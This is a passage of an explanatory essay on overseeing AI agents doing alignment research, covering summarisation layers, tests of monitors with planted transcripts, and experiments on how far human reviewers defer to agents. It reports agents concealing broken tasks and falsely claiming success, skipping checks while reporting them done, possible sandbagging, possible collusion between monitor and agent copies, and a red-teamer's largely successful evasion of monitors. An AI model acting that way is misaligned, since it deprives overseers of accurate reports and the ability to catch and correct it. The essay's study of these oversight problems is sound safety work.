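This is a problem for anyone who relies on summaries. "Twenty studies found no sign of scheming" sounds twice as good as "ten studies", and agents can produce the extra ten with little effort. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown to everyone involved. Ruth could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, so that she has fewer results to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that she would be trusting the agent's judgement of what matters.

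### Why Leike and Carlsmith are more hopeful

Leike (2026) agrees that the hardest part is unsolved, and reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite devoting much of its oversight research to them. But he doesn't think a company has to solve them before it can automate alignment research. In his view, it needs a model that is as good as people at this research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. People can read and understand such a model's work because alignment is their own field. Leike argues that if people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, a model of human ability could too.

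Leike also thinks much of the research has a measurable goal. One example is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. Researchers measure how much of the gap in ability between the two models the stronger one recovers despite its weak teacher. For other areas, he suggests writing a detailed marking scheme and revising it until agents find it hard to exploit.

His main evidence that alignment is improving comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into bad behaviour and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. This claim has the same weaknesses as Ruth's halved rate of deception, and Leike calls the measure "very imperfect". But Anthropic did examine the most worrying assumption. Its researchers looked for signs inside Claude Opus 4.5 that it recognised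 tests, found training data that caused much of this recognition, and removed it. The final model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. So researchers can at least partly test an assumption that none of the checks in Ruth's table would expose, if someone thinks of it.

Leike's argument is strongest for one agent whose output a person has time to read, and weaker for a large team. It also no longer holds once models become much more capable than people. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" with models far beyond human ability.

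This optimism relies partly on the idea that checking is easier than doing. That is clearly true of some research. A program could check every step of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example. But replicating Ruth's result might cost as much as the original experiment. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* distinguishes work that is merely expensive to verify from other work that is hard to verify, and expects AI to automate the expensive kind much sooner. Replication is the expensive kind, but a laboratory can't be certain that its test measures deception, however much it spends.

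In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers a related argument for optimism, that if people could have solved alignment without AI, they must be able to recognise good alignment research. He replies that this only shows they can recognise good research by other people. When Ruth reads a colleague's report, she judges the colleague as well as the text. She may know that he would have mentioned 39 failed methods. In Carlsmith's terms, she combines evidence about the output with evidence about the process that produced it. Evidence about the process is harder to get for an AI system, so people have to rely more on the output.

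Carlsmith is hopeful about much of alignment research all the same, because he thinks people are good at judging work they can test. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

- In "number go up" research, they ask whether some clear measure improved.
- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, what it means and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics constrain the answers.
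- In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof will settle the matter before they have to decide. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are his main examples.

Ruth's report raises all three kinds of question. The "number go up" question is whether the rate of lies fell from 12% to 6%, which she can judge from a good report and a rerun. The normal science question is whether the test measures deception. She can judge that with more experiments, since a good measure should also predict what the model does in new situations. The last question is whether the method would keep a far more capable model honest. It is conceptual at least until such a model exists, so a report gives her an argument but little to check it against.

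Carlsmith thinks that a large part of alignment research is normal science. Experiments on models are quick, often need relatively little computing, and can study both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. He is cautiously optimistic that this kind of work would be enough to build an automated researcher as good as the best human experts. But he accepts that a safety case, the argument that a particular system is safe enough, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues largely agree with him on this. They differ more on how far good experimental work can make up for weak judgement in combining the evidence.

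### An experiment on research judgement

If people can't judge all of this research, they might let AI systems judge some of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the research judgement of 20 models with that of human experts. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model to a high score. The model under test, called the Researcher, decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, called the Coder, wrote and ran the code and sent back a report. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for AI work.

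Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the Researcher's job under the same limits, with at least two experts on each task, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

for the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average it therefore needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Final scores, regardless of the computing used, have improved much more slowly and doubled about every 15 months.

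The Researcher's position was similar to Ruth's. It never saw the Coder's code, so it had to judge experiments from reports and measurements. To find out whether this did any harm, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it could see everything and 0.84 when it worked from the Coder's reports. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a substantial loss.

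The reports Ruth gets would probably be worse than these. A monitor checked each report before the Researcher read it, and the Researcher could ask another model questions about the Coder's transcript. Most importantly, a scoring program measured each result, so the Researcher always had a measure of its progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks without the scores. On these, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt the messy versions, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models compare with people.

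The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A reviewer that rarely makes such checks would struggle to notice that a halved rate of deception was one lucky result out of 40.

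*TasteVal* therefore supports delegating some parts of review. A model that designs efficient experiments could probably suggest useful follow-up tests for Ruth, and might run them for far less than an expert would cost. But the tasks are deliberately easy to score, and the researcher doesn't choose the problem. None of them requires a judgment like whether a test of deception measures deception. When Jaffe and Sherburn checked their own experiment for cheating, they gave an auditing model the full transcripts and logs instead of relying on reports, and confirmed its flags by hand.

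### Proposed remedies

Leike suggests having agents replicate the most interesting results many times. This would easily catch results that were due to luck, provided that the agents report every attempt. It wouldn't catch a mistaken assumption that the replicating agents share. A reply to Leike's post raises this objection and argues that people trust human science because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. To catch shared mistakes, the second team would need a different model, a different test or human researchers who had not read the first report.

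His other suggestion, giving agents a measurable goal, requires a measure that stays accurate while thousands of agents optimize for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect keeping measures accurate to become harder when agents also invent them, because a flaw in one measure would spread to all the research that uses it.

Both Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents on work that people can check and hoping that good performance carries over to work they can't. Carlsmith describes a way to test this using physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can mark only the first two. Researchers train a model on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level three. He warns that the test fails if the model is scheming, since it could behave well only where people can check. Bowkis and colleagues add that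 the agent has to learn the right skill from the easy task. An agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests will be no better at judging honesty than those tests are.

Another approach is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. For example, a system could split a difficult question into easier ones, or two models could argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however cleverly someone divided up the task. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting a question helps only if the smaller questions are easier to judge. They also know of no satisfactory method for combining the answers when those are probabilities with shared sources of error. In some safety cases, engineers already map how pieces of evidence depend on each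 other, and such maps might help with the dependencies that people know about.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a better kind of summary, called a compactification. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it learned, and people could check those few properly. The compactification would be scored by how well a separate agent could predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone. Ruth would have much less to read and far fewer dependencies to worry about. But the score measures agreement with the original conclusions, so if they all rest on the same mistake, a compactification could score well by preserving it.

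To find out whether any of these methods works, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI assistance helps those people find them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by agents, looks for them. They also suggest giving non-experts work that experts can mark, or testing agents on finished research too recent to be in their training data. These tests resemble the use of planted flaws in Ruth's laboratory, but here the flaws are in the reasoning. The tests would therefore measure the recognition rate that was assumed in the earlier calculations.

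The tests rely on questions that people have been able to settle, so they can't directly measure how well reviewers would judge arguments that no expert can assess. They would also take staff, computing and time away from other work. Carlsmith considers a shortage of these resources an extremely serious way for the whole project to fail, and says he has no "fancy responses" to it beyond doing the work and making the time.

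## Tests of the AI systems that summarise and flag

The summariser and the monitor determine what Ruth sees, so a mistake by either can hide a bad transcript from her even if she is careful. Researchers can measure these mistakes by checking summaries against the original transcripts, or by planting bad transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags.

### Summaries of summaries

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A week of transcripts is far above the limit, so the summariser has to work in layers. In February 2025 Anthropic described one way to do this, called hierarchical summarisation. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, used it to look for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. They were monitoring customers, but Anthropic has since used the same method on its own agents. It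 works as follows:

1. A model reads a single interaction, which consists of a user's input and Claude's response and can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including images. It condenses this into a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these short summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the kinds of use, discusses possible harms and cites typical interactions.
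3. The model also rates how harmful the behaviour is, following written definitions and examples. The rating determines which reports go to a person.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The usual alternative is a classifier, a model that scores each interaction separately. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same either way, but a report on 300 interactions could show that the user only asked Claude to click on advertisements.

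Classifiers also tend to miss harms that their designers didn't think of. The summariser had a list of harms too, but its instructions were to also flag anything else clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

Both advantages would help Ruth. When 40 agents each try a training method and only one seems to halve deception, a monitor that reads the transcripts one by one has no reason to flag any of the 39 failures. A model that reads all 40 summaries together could flag the one success as probably lucky.

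Anthropic staff tested the first layer by comparing summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries at least mostly accurate and 98% at least mostly complete. If the same rates applied to Ruth's transcripts, about eight of the 200 summaries behind a report would have serious inaccuracies and about four would have serious omissions. The averages also don't show how well the summariser handles the rare transcripts that matter most. If ten transcripts in a million are bad, a summariser could leave out the crucial fact in all ten and still score 98% for completeness.

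The second layer is harder to test because its reports draw more abstract conclusions. Sumers and colleagues say the reports were highly reliable in practice, but give no figure. Their reviewers normally checked the originals only when a report suggested a violation, which works well for finding false accusations but is unlikely to find violations the report left out.

### What OpenAI learned from novels

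The method comes from an attempt to summarise books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until only one summary was left. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten.

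Leike was one of the project's two managers. Its purpose was already oversight, as Wu and colleagues wanted people to be able to judge work they had no time to read. The work was divided into steps, and a person could rate any one of them by reading only the text that went into it. Without these steps, each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect, because someone would have had to read the whole book.

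For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's on a scale of one to seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors carried over from each layer to the next. Someone who checked only the steps would therefore have overrated the final summaries.

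One of the errors came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A model that read only this summary could not have detected the error.

Wu and colleagues also worried about details that become important only later, as in a detective story, and about themes that build up through many small hints. If each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, the theme disappears. Moving the places where the program cut the text also changed the final summary noticeably.

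They also measured the loss of detail by having a separate model answer questions about books and films from the summaries alone. On a common measure of overlap with the correct answers, it scored 21.0 with the collected summaries from one layer down and 18.5 with the final summary.

Current models can read a whole novel at once and would probably recognise the invitation to dance. But thousands of agents produce far more text than any model can take in, so summarisers still have to work in layers and decide what to leave out.

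### Two words per transcript

Suppose Ruth's laboratory has grown and its agents now produce 10,000 transcripts a week, each 20,000 words long. A model condenses each transcript to 200 words. Another model sorts the summaries into 50 groups and writes a 400-word report on each group. At 240 words a minute, Ruth's reading time shrinks as follows:

| Layer | Documents | Total words | Reading time |
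|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 10,000 | 200,000,000 | about 14,000 hours |
| Summaries | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | about 140 hours |
| Reports | 50 | 20,000 | under an hour and a half |

Ruth can now read everything in a morning. But each report covers 200 transcripts in 400 words, an average of two words per transcript. If each layer keeps a rare but important detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches Ruth 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the time. A third layer would lower this to 51%.

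How often a summariser drops a detail depends on the detail. It would probably keep a stolen password, because that is obviously important. It is more likely to drop the fact that an agent took its arithmetic questions from a public website. That fact matters only if another transcript shows that the training text includes the same website, and the model that summarised the first transcript did not have the second.

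Common problems can also look rare. Suppose 20 of the 200 agents covered by a report skipped the same check, and the first layer mentions this only one time in ten. The skipped check then appears in only two of the 200 summaries that the report-writing model reads. If the report mentions the problem at all, Ruth will think it affected 1% of the agents when it affected 10%.

If a report includes references to the original transcripts, Ruth can check a statement she doubts by following it back through the summary to the transcript. But the references don't help her find details that the report leaves out. To find those, she has to draw transcripts at random and check whether their important details reached the report. She could also plant a detail in one transcript and see whether it reaches her.

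A laboratory could reduce omissions by grouping the transcripts in two ways and producing a full set of reports for each grouping. If each set included a given detail 64% of the time and their omissions were independent, at least one set would include it 87% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because the same model would tend to omit the same details both times, and Ruth would have twice as much to read.

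### Agents' reports on their own work

A summary takes less compute if the agent that did the work writes it. That agent already has the details and aim of the work in its context, while an independent model has to read all 20,000 words. But people and automated tests judge agents partly by their reports, so training can reward an agent for sounding successful.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All clean" after a tool's output ended with "No fixes applied". The output showed only that the tool had finished running, not that it had found no errors. The agent may have misread the line without meaning to mislead, but Ruth would be misinformed either way.

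*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reviews work by several researchers who compared agents' reports with what the agents did. In one kind of test, researchers make a task impossible, for example by breaking a tool or removing a file, and see whether the agent admits it. Some agents concealed the problem and reported success. Another kind compares an agent's claim to have finished with the final state of the system it was working on. This works well for a task such as repairing a program, but it can't show whether a research conclusion is justified.

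Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. The review cites Tang and colleagues (2026), who looked for misaligned behaviour in 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. Because that percentage covers only the misaligned episodes, Ruth can't tell from it how many of the reports on her desk are false. Anthropic and OpenAI now track false claims of success in their own models.

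False claims can also spread within an AI research team. The agent that writes the final report may not have done the work, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If Ruth's summariser worked from the agents' reports instead of their transcripts, it could summarise 200 unverified claims on one page as if they were established.

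An independent model avoids this only if it reads the transcript. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, describes tests by Greenblatt in which models skipped checks and reported the results as checked. Their accounts were convincing enough to fool other models that reviewed the work. His tasks were harder and more unusual than most, which probably made the problem more visible. But when he confronted the models, they immediately admitted what they had done. Ruth could therefore have every agent answer a direct question about which checks it skipped. This would take little effort and might catch many careless reports, though it would be much less useful against an agent that was deliberately hiding something.

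A report can also include evidence for its claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends that agents state what they have established, under what conditions, and what still needs checking. In one of its example sentences, an agent reports that a program started in 19 milliseconds with a "mock client", a stand-in for the software that would normally connect to it. A reader can see that the agent hasn't shown that the program works with the real software. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions. The paper also presents a tool for detecting unfaithful reports, but it misses some and raises false alarms about others, so it can't replace human review.

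*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an independent view of a run that keeps more of the original. The view sorts the agent's actions by task, shows each one beside the evidence for it and its place in the transcript, and preserves explicit links between tasks. In the case of Ruth's stolen password, such a link could connect the settings file that the agent read during one task to the account that it used in another. However, a view that includes the evidence can't be as short as a 200-word summary.

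Sumers and colleagues' ratings give some reason to prefer an independent summariser, because their summariser had no work of its own to defend. But the researchers didn't compare its summaries with agents' own reports on the same runs. A laboratory could do this by planting flaws in several runs, having the agent and an independent model each summarise every run, and counting how often each one mentions the flaw.

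### Planted transcripts

Companies already test their monitors with planted flaws. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic and OpenAI construct transcripts containing the kind of harmful acts a misaligned agent might attempt, then check whether the monitor flags them. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

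Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the results of an early test of a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5. The monitor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts containing subtle attacks. It also flagged all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute, 98% of 46 attacks from researchers connected with Apollo Research, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include a harmful act.

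The edited transcripts are probably the most realistic of these, but there are very few. A monitor that catches only 55% of such transcripts would have a 5% chance of catching five out of five. The 91% figure comes from a much larger sample, but it applies only to attacks like the ones Anthropic invented.

By April, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 as the monitor for agents based on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) compares two versions of this monitor, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that writes out its reasoning first.

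| Transcripts | Flagged with an immediate verdict | Flagged after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Test agents attempting a hidden side task, without extended reasoning | 89% | 94% |
| Attacks written by staff in an exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal cases of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases | 90% | 87% |
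| The same set, with long harmless text before each case | 68% | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The version that reasons first did better on most synthetic attacks, but it flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic. That means 10,000 flags per million items checked instead of 3,000, and most of the extra flags are probably false.

This version caught every synthetic transcript but only five of the seven real cases. Seven cases are too few to show that real misconduct is harder to detect, but the two misses are a reason not to expect 100% detection in practice. The drop on long transcripts is more worrying for an AI research team, because research agents often work for hours and the harmful part may be a few lines among hundreds of pages.

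Anthropic also runs a monitor that is given only the agent's reasoning and output, not the instructions and files the agent received. It flagged 96% of attacks chosen for their stealth, but only 72% of synthetic passages in which a model reasoned in a misaligned way. In some of the passages it missed, the model considered a harmful act and decided against it, which an overseer would still want to know.

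Planted transcripts measure how well a monitor catches attacks someone thought of, but an agent that looks for weaknesses could do better than the average planted attack. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. About half of the strategies largely failed against the version that answers immediately, and about three quarters against the one that reasons first. The best strategy got past both almost every time. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and thinks it unlikely that Mythos Preview would reliably find and use the rest without help.

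Another worry is that a monitor might deliberately overlook misconduct by an agent based on the same model. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview would do this for another copy of itself and saw no sign that it did. The company ran only a few of these tests, used another model to grade most of them, and admits that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

All of these tests concern harmful acts. Anthropic explicitly excludes honest mistakes from the threats considered in its April report, so its detection rates don't measure whether a monitor would catch a problem like the memorised arithmetic answers in Ruth's laboratory. To find out whether a monitor can catch unsound research, a company would have to plant flawed experiments as well as harmful acts.

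### From a flag to a person

A monitor's detection rate covers only the first stage. The February report's 91%, for example, comes from a test of the monitor alone. Anthropic didn't test the filter that came next, which could have discarded any of the planted transcripts before a person saw them.

In April, Anthropic staff tested the second stage by adding five planted transcripts to a day of ordinary traffic. It brought four of them to a researcher's attention, which is encouraging because this stage discards 95% of the flags it receives. But with only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Even at 80%, a monitor that flags 94% of bad transcripts would leave about a quarter of them unseen by any person. Anthropic didn't run a similar test on flags from the monitor that receives only reasoning and output. It also changed the filters regularly without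 measuring whether they still kept the right cases.

Two incidents show how a first-stage rate can mislead. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, so they would count as successes in a test of the monitor alone. But the second stage didn't pass either on, probably because it concentrates on more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic says it would have liked to see them. The same system did alert researchers to several of the most dangerous actions during the model's internal use, and to some cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed.

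Hierarchical summarisation is part of this later stage because it helps determine which flagged cases a researcher sees. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company says it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". They know of no published test of the human reviewers at any company. Apollo Research has tested automated reviewers at both Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into real transcripts, but those tests end before human review. Pistillo and colleagues say even a full test would probably overstate how often failures are caught, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

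Anthropic argues that its monitoring can be useful without catching every harmful act. If an agent misbehaves several times, catching it once may be enough to start an investigation. In the invented laboratory, where the end-to-end detection rate is 44%, an agent that misbehaved three times would have an 82% chance of being caught at least once if the chances of detection were independent. They might not be, because an agent that repeats a method the monitor misses could escape every time.

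Anthropic supports its claim that an agent would probably attack more than once with a short calculation. Suppose an agent has n good opportunities and takes each with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it attacks exactly once is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of attacking exactly once is highest when p is 1/n, and for large n it is then about 37%. So even an agent that chose this p would attack either more than once or not at all about 63% of the time.

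But that 63% includes the roughly 37% of cases in which the agent never attacks. It attacks two or more times in only about 26% of cases, so if it attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it does so only once. An agent with a lower p would be even more likely to stop at one attack. The calculation shows that an agent can't easily arrange to attack exactly once, but not that an agent which has attacked once will probably attack again. That would be true only if the agent took its opportunities more often.

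Anthropic's best guess is that its monitors catch most kinds of misconduct by coding agents at a high rate, except strategic sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse work than it could. An agent that sandbagged on Ruth's question might stay within its permissions and hand in a study that looks competent but contains a weak test of arithmetic. The monitor would have no forbidden action to flag, and the summary could describe the study accurately without revealing that the agent could have done better.

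## Experiments on people who review AI work

After the monitor and the summariser have run, the outcome depends on Ruth's judgement. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that experts who work with an agent use less of their own judgement than they think. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026) recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each did a data analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

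The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members. Participants had about an hour to estimate how much the programme raised the farms' productivity, and then recommended either extending it or ending it. Along the way they made four choices, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Another choice was whether the estimate should cover all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme.

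For each participant, coin flips decided which options the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for those options, leave the data alone, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

They chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the opposite coin flip would have reversed about 72% of the choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives agreement rates for the four choices: 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting of the data, 82%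 for the method of comparison and 81% for the farms to include.

Some participants had already taken a side before the agent made its case. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

Afterwards the participants remembered most of their choices accurately. But when Herdagdelen and colleagues asked for their reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a similar result from before AI agents. A manipulated asking price swayed experienced estate agents' valuations of a house as much as it swayed students', but most of the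 estate agents, unlike the students, didn't admit it.

So a laboratory can't find out how much Ruth defers to her agents by asking her. It would learn more by comparing her written reasons with the agents' reports, or by secretly varying what the agents recommend.

### From small choices to a recommendation

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, again chosen by coin flip, but this had less effect. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the overall effect on recommendations was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both are one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests.

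By that stage the agent had less room to persuade participants, because they had an estimate and the cooperative had given them a threshold of 3–4% higher productivity to compare it with. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, and participants had mostly followed the agent on those. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the agent's positions on those choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

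For oversight, this may matter more than the 86%. Suppose Ruth's laboratory has a rule to drop training text only if arithmetic scores fall by less than one point. Even if she applies the rule strictly and makes the final decision herself, the agents may already have determined the outcome on Tuesday, when they chose the arithmetic test and the size of the small models.

The experiment doesn't show that participants were wrong to follow the agent. Both options were reasonable, so an analyst with no strong preference lost nothing by accepting a good argument. The experiment also can't distinguish participants who were persuaded from those who just went along. Herdagdelen and colleagues deliberately gave the agent strong preferences to measure their effect, and they used only one task. As KIberblick notes, they registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, but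 the 72-point effect is too large for that to explain much of it.

The comparison with people working alone is weak. Mediafax reports that another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts who had an agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. But the 11 were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. Still, a person who ignores the agent isn't necessarily more accurate.

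The participants were present when each choice came up, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that experts in this position still make the decisions that matter. Ruth reads about the choices later, if her summary mentions them at all, so she has fewer chances to disagree. But her job is to find faults, while the participants' job was to finish an analysis. A better test for her case would be to give reviewers a finished analysis with some indefensible choices and count how many they rejected.

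Reviewers' own preferences can also make them less critical. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that scientists rated AI-generated ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel, when they resembled the scientists' own ideas. If agents learn what Ruth likes to read, their proposals may get an easier review without being any better.

### Catching actual mistakes

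In other experiments, researchers know the AI system is wrong, so they can count errors. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments from July 2026 in which Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues gave 3,132 people difficult questions along with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Participants could always answer "I don't know". With the suggestions, they did this far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of that of people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

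The participants were members of the public answering questions they found hard, and Ruth knows far more about her field. But she is in a similar position when an agent's work goes beyond what she knows, and the best response is often to admit that she can't judge it. A review form that offers only "approve" and "reject" makes that harder.

An early landmark for code is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, and trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques that identified them. The AI critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but also reported some that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The person therefore helped mainly by throwing out false alarms, which is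 also what Ruth does with most of her flags.

People have an even smaller role in later work. OpenAI's auto-review, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, is a model that reviews agents' actions without a person supervising at the time. In Anthropic's tests of agents with hidden harmful tasks, the best AI monitor did better than a human control group, even though it raised many false alarms, according to DIGIT.

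Human reviewers may also become less accurate as models learn from their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers, before and after the model had this common kind of training. The training didn't make the answers more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 points on programming problems. This directly supports Bowkis and colleagues' worry that training removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Ruth has more than ten minutes for a flagged case, but much less for each result in a twelve-page summary.

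Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that experienced programmers also take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other people have taken fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. These habits are reasonable with a careful colleague, but reviewers learn very little from them when an agent writes fluently whether or not it is right.

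### Evidence, warnings and deciding first

Showing reviewers an explanation helps if it makes checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI system that sometimes chose the wrong exit. On hard mazes, people who could follow the system's route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its choice of exit. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because anyone could check the answer without it. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

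Ruth's flags come with short explanations of why a transcript looks wrong. By this reasoning, a paragraph of plausible prose would help her little, because checking it takes as much work as examining the case from scratch. For the memorised arithmetic answers, the monitor should show her a test question beside the identical line of training text, which she could verify in ten seconds. This works only for faults that can be proved so briefly. A person can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it is open or blocked, but no single line of a transcript shows that a test of deception measures the wrong thing.

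Telling people to be careful does much less. In an experiment that Requarth describes, people wrote essays on contentious subjects while a biased AI system suggested how to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions, and most of them didn't notice. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. Knowing about AI may not help either. In another study, people who knew more about it were more confident about how well they had solved law-school admission questions with ChatGPT, but judged their own performance less accurately. Requarth adds that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to look for unnoticed changes in their thinking. He suspects that scientific training gives only partial protection.

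Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI system's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they learn its decision before they form their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways to slow people down, including asking them for a first answer or making them wait for the AI system's answer. These measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants also liked them least, which matters in a company where reviewers can ask for a different tool.

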